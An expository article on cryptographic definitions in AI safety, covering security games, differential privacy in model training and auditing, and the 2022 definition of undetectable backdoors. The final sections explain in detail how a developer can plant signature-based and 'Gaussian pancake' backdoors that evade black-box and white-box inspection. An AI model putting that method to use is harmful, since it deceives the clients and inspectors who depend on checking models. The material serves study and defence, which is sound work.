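# Cryptographic definitions in AI safety: backdoors, watermarks and latent knowledge

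## What a cryptographic definition is and how cryptographers revise one

Cryptography is the study of methods for communicating and computing securely when an adversary tries to read, forge or alter what others send. A cryptographic definition states mathematically what "securely" means for one kind of method. Most definitions are written as a security game, a fixed procedure between a challenger, which runs the method honestly, and an adversary, which tries to defeat it. The method is secure if no permitted adversary wins much more often than it would by guessing. Since the 2000s, and mostly since 2021, researchers have applied this approach to machine learning and AI safety. They have written definitions for the privacy of training data, for backdoors (hidden changes that make a model behave differently on certain inputs), for watermarks in generated text, and for the problem of getting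 a model to report what it knows.

Before 1982 cryptographers had schemes and attacks but hardly any definitions. They trusted a scheme only after smart people had failed to break it, as Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) defined what it means to keep a message private, built a scheme, and proved that the scheme met the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard.

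### A game built from a ballot

Suppose that polling stations in a referendum send each vote, "yes" or "no", to a counting office, and that all of them encrypt with the same secret key k. The scheme is deterministic: the same vote under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper does not know k. She can, however, cast votes of her own and watch the wire, so she gets hold of the encryption of "yes" and the encryption of "no". When her neighbour votes she compares. She has read the ballot without learning anything about the key, and a stronger cipher would not have stopped her. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* contains nearly the same attack, and Garg (2026), in *Private-Key Cryptography*, gives the game that captures it:

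1. The challenger draws a random key k and flips a coin b, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. The adversary requests encryptions of any messages it likes, then names two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger encrypts m0 if b = 0 and m1 if b = 1, and hands over the result, c*.
4. The adversary may request more encryptions, including those of m0 and m1. It then outputs a guess at b, and wins if the guess is right.

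For the ballot, m0 is "yes" and m1 is "no", padded to the same length. The adversary requests the encryption of "yes", answers 0 if it matches c* and 1 if it does not, and wins every time. An adversary that ignores c* and tosses a coin wins half the time, so cryptographers measure an adversary's advantage, the distance between its probability of winning and 1/2. The eavesdropper who requests the encryption of "yes" has an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible. The argument relies only on the cipher being deterministic, so it rules out every deterministic scheme. Randomising the encryption fixes this by making the encryptions of two "yes" votes look unrelated. For each vote m, the station draws a fresh random string r and sends the pair (r, F(k, r) ⊕ m), where F is a keyed scrambling function and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ.

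The definition is strong because the adversary picks the two messages itself and only has to tell them apart, so any leak at all is enough to win. In the handout's example, the word "attack" is odd and "retreat" is even when read as numbers, so a cipher that leaked only whether a message is odd or even could give away a battle plan.

No scheme of this kind can keep every adversary's advantage at exactly zero. An adversary can always guess the key and test the guess on a few trial encryptions. If the key has λ bits, the guess is right with probability 2^−λ, and the adversary then wins for certain. Otherwise it tosses a coin. Its advantage is half of 2^−λ, or 2^−129 for a 128-bit key. The definition therefore allows a negligible advantage, meaning that for every constant c the advantage falls below 1/λ^c once λ, the security parameter that designers raise to make attacks harder, is large enough.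 The definition also limits the adversary to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, because an adversary with unlimited time could try all the keys.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other with more than negligible advantage. The distributions can still be very different. For example, encrypted "yes" votes and encrypted "no" votes can be indistinguishable to anyone without the secret key k, while anyone who holds k can tell them apart immediately. Claims that a watermark or a backdoor is undetectable are also claims of computational indistinguishability, but about texts or models instead of ciphertexts.

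### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers show how to turn any winning adversary into an algorithm for a problem they believe is hard, because nobody can check every efficient adversary individually. For the randomised ballot, the problem is to distinguish F, used with a secret key, from a truly random function. If no efficient algorithm can do so by querying the function, F is a pseudorandom function.

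Garg sketches the argument. Suppose an adversary A wins the ballot game with advantage ε. An algorithm B, given access to a box containing either F or a random function on n-bit strings, acts as A's challenger. Whenever A requests an encryption of m, B draws a random r, queries the box on r, receives y, and returns (r, y ⊕ m). B flips a coin b and prepares the challenge c* in the same way. If A guesses b correctly, B answers that the box contains F.

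If the box contains F, A is playing the real game and wins with probability 1/2 + ε. If the box contains a random function, the string that masks the challenge vote is random and hides the vote completely, unless the same r came up in one of A's q other requests. Such a repeat happens with probability at most q/2^n. So the probability that B answers "F" is higher in the first case than in the second by at least ε − q/2^n. If F is pseudorandom, this difference must be negligible, and then so is ε.

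Such a proof shows less than the phrase "provable security" suggests, which is why Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, prefers "security reduction". The proof rests on an unproved assumption. As explained in the handout, this is hard to avoid because an unconditional proof for a scheme like the ballot would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture. Such a security proof also covers only what the game allows the adversary to do. If the game leaves out the radiation that a decryption device gives off, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who measures it.

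Reductions are still useful, and Damgård gives a good example. Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encryption with RSA, by exploiting the decrypting party's error messages. His attack bypassed the RSA problem without helping to solve it. Any reduction from the RSA problem to breaking the standard, even an inefficient one, would have ruled out an attack of that kind.

A reduction's efficiency matters when choosing a key length. Suppose the best algorithm for the underlying problem takes 2^80 operations. If the reduction turns an attack that takes time T into a solution that takes about time T, it is tight, and every attack must take at least about 2^80 operations. If the solution takes time T², the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least about 2^40 operations, which ordinary computers can easily perform.

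Security statements can be asymptotic or concrete. An asymptotic statement describes what happens as λ grows without limit. A concrete statement gives the estimated number of operations the best known attack needs at the parameters in use, expressed in bits, where k bits means about 2^k operations. The two can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by its model Claude, on the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rest on the hardness of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security levels. The attack is therefore a theoretical advance that leaves the practical security of the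 standards unchanged. A particular neural network has a fixed size and no key length to increase, so an asymptotic theorem about networks has to be translated into a concrete statement before it applies to any one of them.

### Hard problems and the tools built on them

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, for instances drawn from a stated distribution, because keys are random and an attacker can exploit the easy ones. Goldwasser and Micali made this point in 1982 and retold Michael Rabin's argument showing how average-case hardness can sometimes be derived from another assumption.

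If factoring N, the product of two large primes, is hard, then finding square roots modulo N is hard for at least 99% of the numbers that have one. To see why, suppose a "magic box" finds a root for just 1% of them. We choose a random i and give the box i² mod N. This square has four roots, and the box's answer can't depend on which one we chose, so half the time that it answers, it returns a root x other than i or −i. The greatest common divisor of N and x − i is then a prime factor of N. For example, if N = 21 and i = 2, the square is 4. If the box returns 5, whose square is also 4 modulo 21, the greatest common divisor of 21 and 3 is 3. Each try succeeds with probability 0.5%, so factoring N takes about 200 tries on average.

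Goldwasser and Micali saw a gap in this. Real messages are not random numbers, and only a vanishing share of numbers encode English sentences. A box that worked only on the squares of sentences would decrypt everybody's mail but would be useless for factoring. Given the square of a sentence, it returns the sentence you started with, and given a random square, it returns nothing. A problem that is hard on average is hard for a particular distribution of inputs, and it may be easy on the inputs that people care about. The same objection applies to results on neural networks, since ordinary training does not draw weights from a distribution that a cryptographer chose for its hardness.

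Three average-case problems come up repeatedly in the work on AI. In learning with errors, there is a secret list of numbers s. Each sample consists of a random list a and the inner product of a and s, modulo some q, plus a small random error. The task is to recover s, or just to distinguish the samples from random numbers. Without the errors, s could be found by solving linear equations. Learning parity with noise is the version with bits, where the inner product is a single 0 or 1 that flips with a fixed probability. In planted clique, each pair of n points in a graph is connected with probability 1/2, then k of the points are picked and all connected to each other. Efficient methods can detect the planted group when k is well above the square root of n. Nobody knows an efficient method for k well below it, even though a random graph on a million points almost never contains a fully connected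 group of even 40 by chance.

Cryptographers build tools from assumptions like these. A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. In the game that defines its security, the adversary collects signatures on messages of its choice and wins if it produces a valid signature on a new message. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rewrites programs. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. iO does not guarantee that the rewritten program hides any particular secret, so proofs that use it have to do without that guarantee.

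### Models as objects in a game

A game involving a machine-learning model must specify what the adversary has access to. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a small number of categories. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. Training also uses random choices, called the training randomness, typically to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access has the full description of the model, including its weights. For undetectable backdoors, what a definition guarantees also depends on whether the party inspecting the model sees the training randomness.

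### What an attack can change

The least disruptive result of a successful attack is that cryptographers give up a construction and keep the definition. For example, after they had defined authenticated encryption, which keeps a message private and exposes any forgery, the US National Security Agency released a scheme for it called dual counter mode. Rogaway read the description and broke the scheme in less than a day. He credits the definition, because having the rules and the goal written down made it fairly obvious where to attack.

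Attacks on parameters are milder. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in the lattice behind the signature scheme HAWK. The resulting attack recovers a key for HAWK-256, a challenge-sized version, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The model also made an attack on the AES-128 cipher, reduced from ten rounds to seven, 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of roughly 8 to 10 bits. After findings like these, designers revisit their estimates of how large the parameters must be.

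An assumption can also fail. Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data relied on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that, with the standard choice of structure, the system is vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack. Cryptographers still use the definition of what such a system should achieve.

The randomised ballot scheme shows why cryptographers sometimes have to change the definition itself. An attacker who intercepts the pair (r, F(k, r) ⊕ m) can XOR its second part with "yes" ⊕ "no", which turns a "yes" into a "no" and a "no" into a "yes". By doing this to every ballot, she reverses the referendum result, even though she cannot read any of the votes and the security proof is still correct. The proof doesn't rule out this attack because the game tested only whether an adversary could read votes, not whether she could alter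 them. Cryptographers therefore wrote a stricter game, in which the adversary may also have any ciphertext decrypted except c* itself. The ballot scheme does not meet this stricter definition, because the adversary can flip the vote in c*, have the altered ciphertext decrypted and work out b.

Published definitions have also needed revision. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared key. In their definition, the adversary receives either the real key or a random one and must tell which it is. They originally required this test to be the adversary's last move. Charles Rackoff then gave an example showing that the definition was too weak for some applications that later use the key, and Rogaway and Bellare dropped the requirement. Rogaway thinks that first attempts at a complex definition usually contain bugs, and that people find them if the definition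 matters.

Attacks that call for a new definition seem to be a minority. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search published cryptography for faults. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to one message but can be opened to every message. Two other proposals failed in an assumption or in the accounting. None of the ten, as Naskrecki describes them, calls for a new definition. These levels can also be hard to separate. The lattice attack of November 2026 weakens an assumption asymptotically but does not affect the parameters in use. An attack has improved a definition in AI safety only if some scheme that counted as secure under the old wording fails under the new one, or the reverse.

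The most literal transfer of the method to AI dates from March. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) treat an AI agent as two algorithms, one that learns a model from data and one that turns a prompt and its context into a result. A predicate φ is true when the result is correct, useful and harmless. In their completeness game there is no adversary, and the system must satisfy φ with probability at least p. In their security game an adversary may, depending on the setting, see the model, query it, tamper with its training data or insert text into its context. The adversary wins if φ is false, and its advantage is its probability of winning minus 1 − p, the failure rate that the completeness game already allows. They also prove that a generator and a filter, each secure for its own half of φ, combine into a system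 that is secure for both. However, they say outright that nobody can implement φ. The challenger in the ballot game only has to compare two bits, but no procedure can determine who won this game, so researchers can use it to organise an argument about a system but not to measure the system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) defines help and harm precisely in a narrower setting, where an attacker and a defender play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the AI advises without knowing which of them is asking. This makes theorems possible but leaves out most of what people use AI for.

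## Differential privacy, a definition that machine learning adopted

Differential privacy limits how much a published result, such as a table of statistics or a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. Its security game resembles the ballot game. The challenger holds two databases that differ in a single record and computes the result from one of them, and the adversary tries to guess which one. Researchers can play this game against real software because anyone can check the adversary's guess, unlike in the game that Villa and colleagues wrote for AI agents.

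### From an attack to a definition

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how much noise a database must add to its answers to keep its records secret. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for an attacker who knows everything about the people in a database except one secret bit each, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker uses what she knows to pick out groups and asks how many people in each group are ill.

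Suppose the database covers 1,000 people and each answer may be off by up to 50. The attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of 1,000 guesses whose counts are all within 50 of the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. Any list that fits is wrong about at most 200 people. If it were wrong about more, it would contain over 100 errors in one direction, say ill people marked as healthy. She asked about the group made up of those people. Its true count is over 100 but its count in her list is 0, and no answer can be within 50 of both. So she learns at least 80% of the secrets.

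This takes 2^1000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient version. The attacker asks about random groups of people, using about as many groups as there are people in the database. The attacker then finds a list that fits the answers by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. The attack works if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 for a database of a million. Some of the same researchers later reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial query system designed to prevent such reconstruction.

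A definition of privacy must rule out more than reconstruction of the whole database. If a database answered every question from a random half of its records, nobody could reconstruct the whole, but the answers could expose everyone in that half.

Semantic security, a definition from encryption, is too strong for databases. Goldwasser and Micali's definition requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing about a message from its ciphertext that she could not have learned without it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed the same standard for databases, that access should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose an adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary can then work out Gross's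 height from a table of average heights, even if Gross is not in the database.

The general proof works in the same way. An informant who knows the data sends the adversary a secret y as y ⊕ r, where r is a random-looking string computed from the published statistics. The message is useless on its own, but anyone who reads the statistics can compute r and recover y. Encryption avoids this problem by giving a key to the recipient and not to the eavesdropper. A key does not help with a database, because the reader and the adversary are the same person.

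Dwork therefore gave up the absolute guarantee for a relative one: whatever harm a publication does to someone, it should be almost as likely if that person's record is left out. In its current form, the definition calls a randomised procedure M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

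The probabilities depend only on M's random choices. The data are fixed and can be the worst case, so the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows every other record. S can be any event that someone might fear, such as the results that would lead an insurer to refuse cover. Taking part can multiply the probability of that event by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra amount δ. The inequality places no limit on the adversary's computing power.

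Cryptographers would normally want ε to be negligible. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the definition without δ, showed why it cannot be negligible here. Replacing a whole database of n records takes n single changes. If each change shifted the results by much less than 1/n, all n together would hardly shift them, and nobody could learn anything from the data.

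They also showed why the definition has to compare probabilities by their ratio. A scheme that picks one person at random and publishes that person's full record exposes somebody completely every time. But changing one of the n records alters the result with probability only 1/n, so the usual measure of distance between distributions is small. A bound on the ratio rules the scheme out, because the published record has probability zero under a database that lacks it. Adding δ to the definition allows the scheme once δ reaches 1/n, so δ should be much smaller than that.

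### One survey, worked through

A teacher uses randomised response to ask 1,000 students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each student secretly tosses two coins, gives the opposite of the true answer if both land heads, and otherwise answers truthfully. A student who has cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

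A "yes" raises the teacher's estimate of the chance that a student cheated from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%. In the security game, her advantage is 1/4, which would make a cipher insecure. The survey can still estimate how many students cheated. If 300 did, the teacher can expect 225 honest and 175 false "yes" answers, 400 in all. She subtracts 250 and doubles the result to get 300, with a typical error of about 27 students.

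The teacher can get a much more accurate count if the students trust her with their true answers. Dwork and McSherry's paper defines the sensitivity of a statistic as the most that one record can change it, which is 1 for a count. The teacher adds random noise to the true count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, where the probability of noise y falls off as e^(−ε|y|). Shifting the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. At the same ε as before, the typical error is 1.3 students.

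Suppose the teacher repeats the original survey the next day and the students toss new coins. A cheater says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, and a student who has not cheated does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, and ε has doubled to about 2.2. Under composition, the epsilons of separate releases add up, at worst. After 100 surveys, the worst case is a ratio of 3^100, but a typical cheater says "yes" about 75 times and "no" about 25 times. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio by 3 and each "no" divides it by 3, so the typical ratio is about 3^50. Programs called privacy accountants track how likely each ratio is and assign the rare extreme ones to δ, which lets them report a smaller ε than the plain sum.

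The same arithmetic applies to group privacy. Suppose two students in a single survey always worked together, so either both cheated or neither did. Two "yes" answers are again nine times as likely if both cheated as if neither did. With five such students, the ratio for five "yes" answers is 3^5 = 243. Dwork showed that, in general, the factor for c linked records is e^(cε).

After the answers are collected, further calculation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the true answers again. For a privately trained model, the guarantee therefore covers everything anyone later does with the weights.

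### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how changing that weight would change the network's error on a batch of examples. One strange example can have a huge gradient, and nobody can work out in general how far it will move the final weights. Private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, imposes a limit at every step:

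1. The program draws a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and uses the total to update the weights.
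4. A privacy accountant combines the losses from all the steps into one ε and δ.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with this method. Training took 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61C, which is less than the C by which a single sequence can move the total, so someone who knew that a sequence was in a certain batch would have a fair chance of noticing its effect. Much of the protection comes from people not knowing which batches a sequence was in. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 13 billion sequences, so each one had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch.

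The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of the sequences that were not in the training data can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those that were. The δ is about one over the number of sequences, so even a scheme that published one training sequence at random would meet the same bound. Gaussian noise does not fail in that all-or-nothing way, but readers can't tell that from ε and δ alone and need to know the method.

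The cost in quality is large:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues say that their model, VaultGemma, performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably does not explain the whole performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and architecture of the older Gemma 2.

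### Attacks as measurements

An adversary's success rate in the game gives a lower bound on ε. In the cheating survey, an adversary who believes every "yes" catches 3/4 of the cheaters and wrongly accuses 1/4 of the others. When δ = 0, the ratio of these two rates can be at most e^ε, so a ratio of 3 means that ε is at least ln 3. Privacy auditing applies this reasoning to software whose ε is in doubt.

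In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its published code trained a network to read handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed δ of 10^−5 and ε of 0.21, about 30 times lower than the state of the art. The auditors mislabeled one image and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 networks with the image in the data and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a network had trained on the image if its error on that image was below a threshold.

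The attack flagged 4,922 of the networks that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not, a ratio of 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of at most about 1.2. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79. When calculating the sensitivity, the code divided by the batch size, 4,096, one time too many, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the network considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues note that training 1,000 networks, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

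An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm one, because a better attack may exist. The audit of Backpropagation Clipping also relied on training the same network many times, which would take far too much compute for a language model. Newer audits include or leave out many examples at random in a single training run, but the lower bound they get on ε is usually looser. VaultGemma's developers report a simpler test. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model had a detectable rate of memorisation. The result is reassuring about copying, but the test is much weaker than the game in the definition.

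Faulty code is common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two databases that differ in one record, using the same random numbers, and compares the internal steps. If a step that should not depend on the data differs between the two runs, the program is leaking information about the data. In their experience, most violations come from errors in the code around the noise generators, such as a sensitivity set too low or a privacy budget added up wrongly.

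All these attacks led to repairs in code, and the definition did not change. Privacy accounting has also changed, though mainly through better proofs. Attacks have helped by showing how much room remains to lower the proved ε. If the best attack on correct code demonstrates a privacy loss close to that ε, no accounting method can prove a much smaller one.

The attacks that shaped the definition came at the start. Reconstruction attacks showed that the problem was real, the Terry Gross argument ruled out the absolute version, and the scheme that publishes one random record ruled out using the usual distance between distributions. Adding δ later changed which schemes count as private, since Gaussian noise fails the 2006 version at every ε. But δ was added to allow useful methods, not to stop an attack, and it made the definition more permissive.

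### Why it was taken up, and what it leaves open

Machine learning has few other guarantees of this kind, and this one probably works mainly because it requires no understanding of the network. The proof for private gradient descent treats each gradient as an arbitrary vector whose length the algorithm caps, so it would hold even for a network that had learned nothing. Composition then extends the bound for one step to 100,000 steps. Developers can also adjust ε to accept a weaker guarantee in return for a better model, whereas a definition that demanded negligible leakage would have prevented them from training a useful model at all.

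The hardest decision is how to set ε, the adjustable number. The mathematics does not identify a safe value, and Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2006 that ε is "chosen by policy". The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after a reconstruction exercise in 2018. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited all added noise in the bureau's statistics and made coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, the preferred method. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concerns that noise had made the figures less accurate and less trusted.

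Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other researchers cosigned, blames political interest and argues that coarsening fails at fine detail. For example, a county like the one in the post might have a brewery and a bottling company in each of two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Suppose the bureau publishes only combined employee counts: 17 for the two North Bend firms, 13 for the two bottlers, and 20 for the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Adding the first two counts, subtracting the third and halving the result shows that the North Bend bottler has 5 employees. This reconstruction attack needs only school algebra. The order is a decision about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and no attack on differential privacy prompted it.

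A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its developers state that repeated sequences count separately. Their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By the group rule, seven copies have an ε of 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million and leaves almost no guarantee. A similar problem affects a long document split over several sequences and a person whose home address appears on many web pages. Protecting people instead of sequences would require knowing which sequences concern the same person.

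Differential privacy deliberately leaves some facts unprotected. If a database shows that smoking causes heart disease, an insurer who knows that someone smokes learns something about that person's health, whether or not the person took part in the study. The definition permits this because otherwise there would be no reason to collect the data. It also permits a privately trained model to repeat anything that enough of its training records have in common, including a widely leaked trade secret or a rumour about a named person.

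## Undetectable backdoors: the 2022 definition and why detection fails

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but trusts the developer to add the noise. A client who pays another company to train a model may worry that the developer has hidden a backdoor in it. Before 2022, researchers who called a backdoor undetectable usually meant that existing detectors missed it, and each better detector led to a better-hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defined undetectability mathematically and proved that some backdoors meet the definition.

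"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or rejects the loan. The bank can measure its accuracy on applications held out of training, but this only tests typical inputs. Snoogle could have built a classifier that approves any application in which a few digits of the requested amount fit a secret pattern. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change those digits.

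### Three algorithms and a key

The definition compares an honest way of making a classifier with a dishonest one. The classifier returns +1 (approve) or −1 (reject), and there are three algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest procedure. It takes examples from the data, makes some random choices and returns a classifier h.
- **Backdoor** takes examples from the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret backdoor key.
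- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x and gets the opposite decision, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data, the classifiers produced by Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable. As in the ballot game, the challenger flips a coin to decide which algorithm to run. The bank receives the classifier but no key, and has to guess which algorithm produced it.

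A backdoored classifier that meets this definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, or the bank could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, inputs that activate the backdoor must be extremely rare in the data. The definition compares a backdooring procedure with Train and gives no test for whether a particular list of weights contains a backdoor.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the bank's access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the bank can't detect it by querying the classifier, and white-box undetectable if the bank can't detect it even with access to all the weights.

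Using an undetectable backdoor may reveal it. Suppose that several customers of the profile-cleaning service compare their old and new applications. If this doesn't help them clean anyone else's, the backdoor is non-replicable. In the formal definition, an adversary has the classifier and can have any inputs it chooses activated. It then tries to produce two nearby inputs that get opposite decisions. For every such adversary, some efficient adversary without access to activated inputs must succeed almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues made the definition comparative because many classifiers have such pairs of inputs anyway.

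Without a further rule, an adversary could have one application activated, pair the result with a slightly different nearby application, and present this as a new success. The definition therefore excludes any pair whose altered input came from Activate, much as the stricter encryption game forbids the adversary from having c* itself decrypted.

### Signatures and black-box undetectability

Before their first construction, Goldwasser and colleagues present a simple check that doesn't quite work. It divides the numbers in an input into n groups and assigns each group a secret bit, which sets whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The backdoor activates if every group meets its condition. An ordinary input passes with probability 2^−n, but anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. The network must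 contain the secret bits to carry out the check, so anyone who reads the network can find them and use the backdoor.

A digital signature removes this weakness, because checking a signature takes only the public key. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the decision that the signed part specifies. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's decision. The backdoor key is the secret signing key.

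Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme. The altered classifier and the original can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who finds such an input without the signing key has forged a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do if the scheme is secure. So however many applications the bank has time to submit, it will get exactly the decisions the original classifier would have given, except with negligible probability. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

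Non-replicability follows from a similar argument. Suppose an adversary has seen many activated applications and produces a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite decisions. If the altered input contains a new valid signature, the adversary has forged a signature. If it doesn't, the pair has nothing to do with the backdoor, and the adversary could have found it without seeing Snoogle's activated applications, because she could have generated her own pair of keys, put her public key into the classifier in place of Snoogle's, and made all the activated applications herself.

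This construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. A signature takes up a few hundred bits, so a photograph has plenty of room but a short loan form may not. The more serious limit is that the check is visible in the weights. A bank that reads the whole network can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ, but it can see that the network verifies signatures, which a loan classifier has no obvious reason to do. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call the check easy to discover by white-box inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to write one such check as a four-layer network that looks more natural, but could not prove that it would go unnoticed.

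### Altered randomness and white-box undetectability

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues used networks in which some weights are supposed to be random. In a random Fourier feature network, each hidden unit has a list of weights g, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and a random offset b. Given an input x, the unit computes cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product. Training leaves the hidden units fixed and fits only the weights used to sum their outputs. The sign of that weighted sum is the network's decision.

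Snoogle draws the lists g from a slightly different distribution, in which the inner product of g with the backdoor key is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-circles, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the unit returns 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total is 3.6 and the unit returns −0.81. Because every unit's output changes sign, the decision also reverses, provided that the original sum was not too close to zero.

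The altered weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction, the weights look like an ordinary Gaussian. Telling this distribution from an ordinary Gaussian without knowing the secret direction is a form of continuous learning with errors, a version of the problem from section 1 that uses real numbers instead of whole numbers modulo q.

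Suppose an inspector can tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Then anyone who wants to know whether a batch of vectors is Gaussian or layered can use them as the hidden weights, fit the final vote in the usual way, and give the finished network to the inspector. This procedure is identical to Train if the vectors are Gaussian and to Backdoor if they are layered, so the inspector's answer reveals which kind they are. The argument covers every efficient inspection method, including those not yet invented. Snoogle can even show the bank its training data and its random choices, because the random numbers look genuine too.

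Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) that a later reduction assumes that lattice problems are hard for classical computers. A quantum attack on lattices would therefore not by itself help a bank that has only classical computers.

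The key can be small. For an input of d numbers and any constant c, Snoogle can choose a key that changes d^(1/c) of them and has Euclidean length 2d^(1/(2c)). With a million numbers and c = 3, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20. But the same key works for every input, so this backdoor is highly replicable. A customer who subtracts her old application from her cleaned one has the key and can sell the same service to others.

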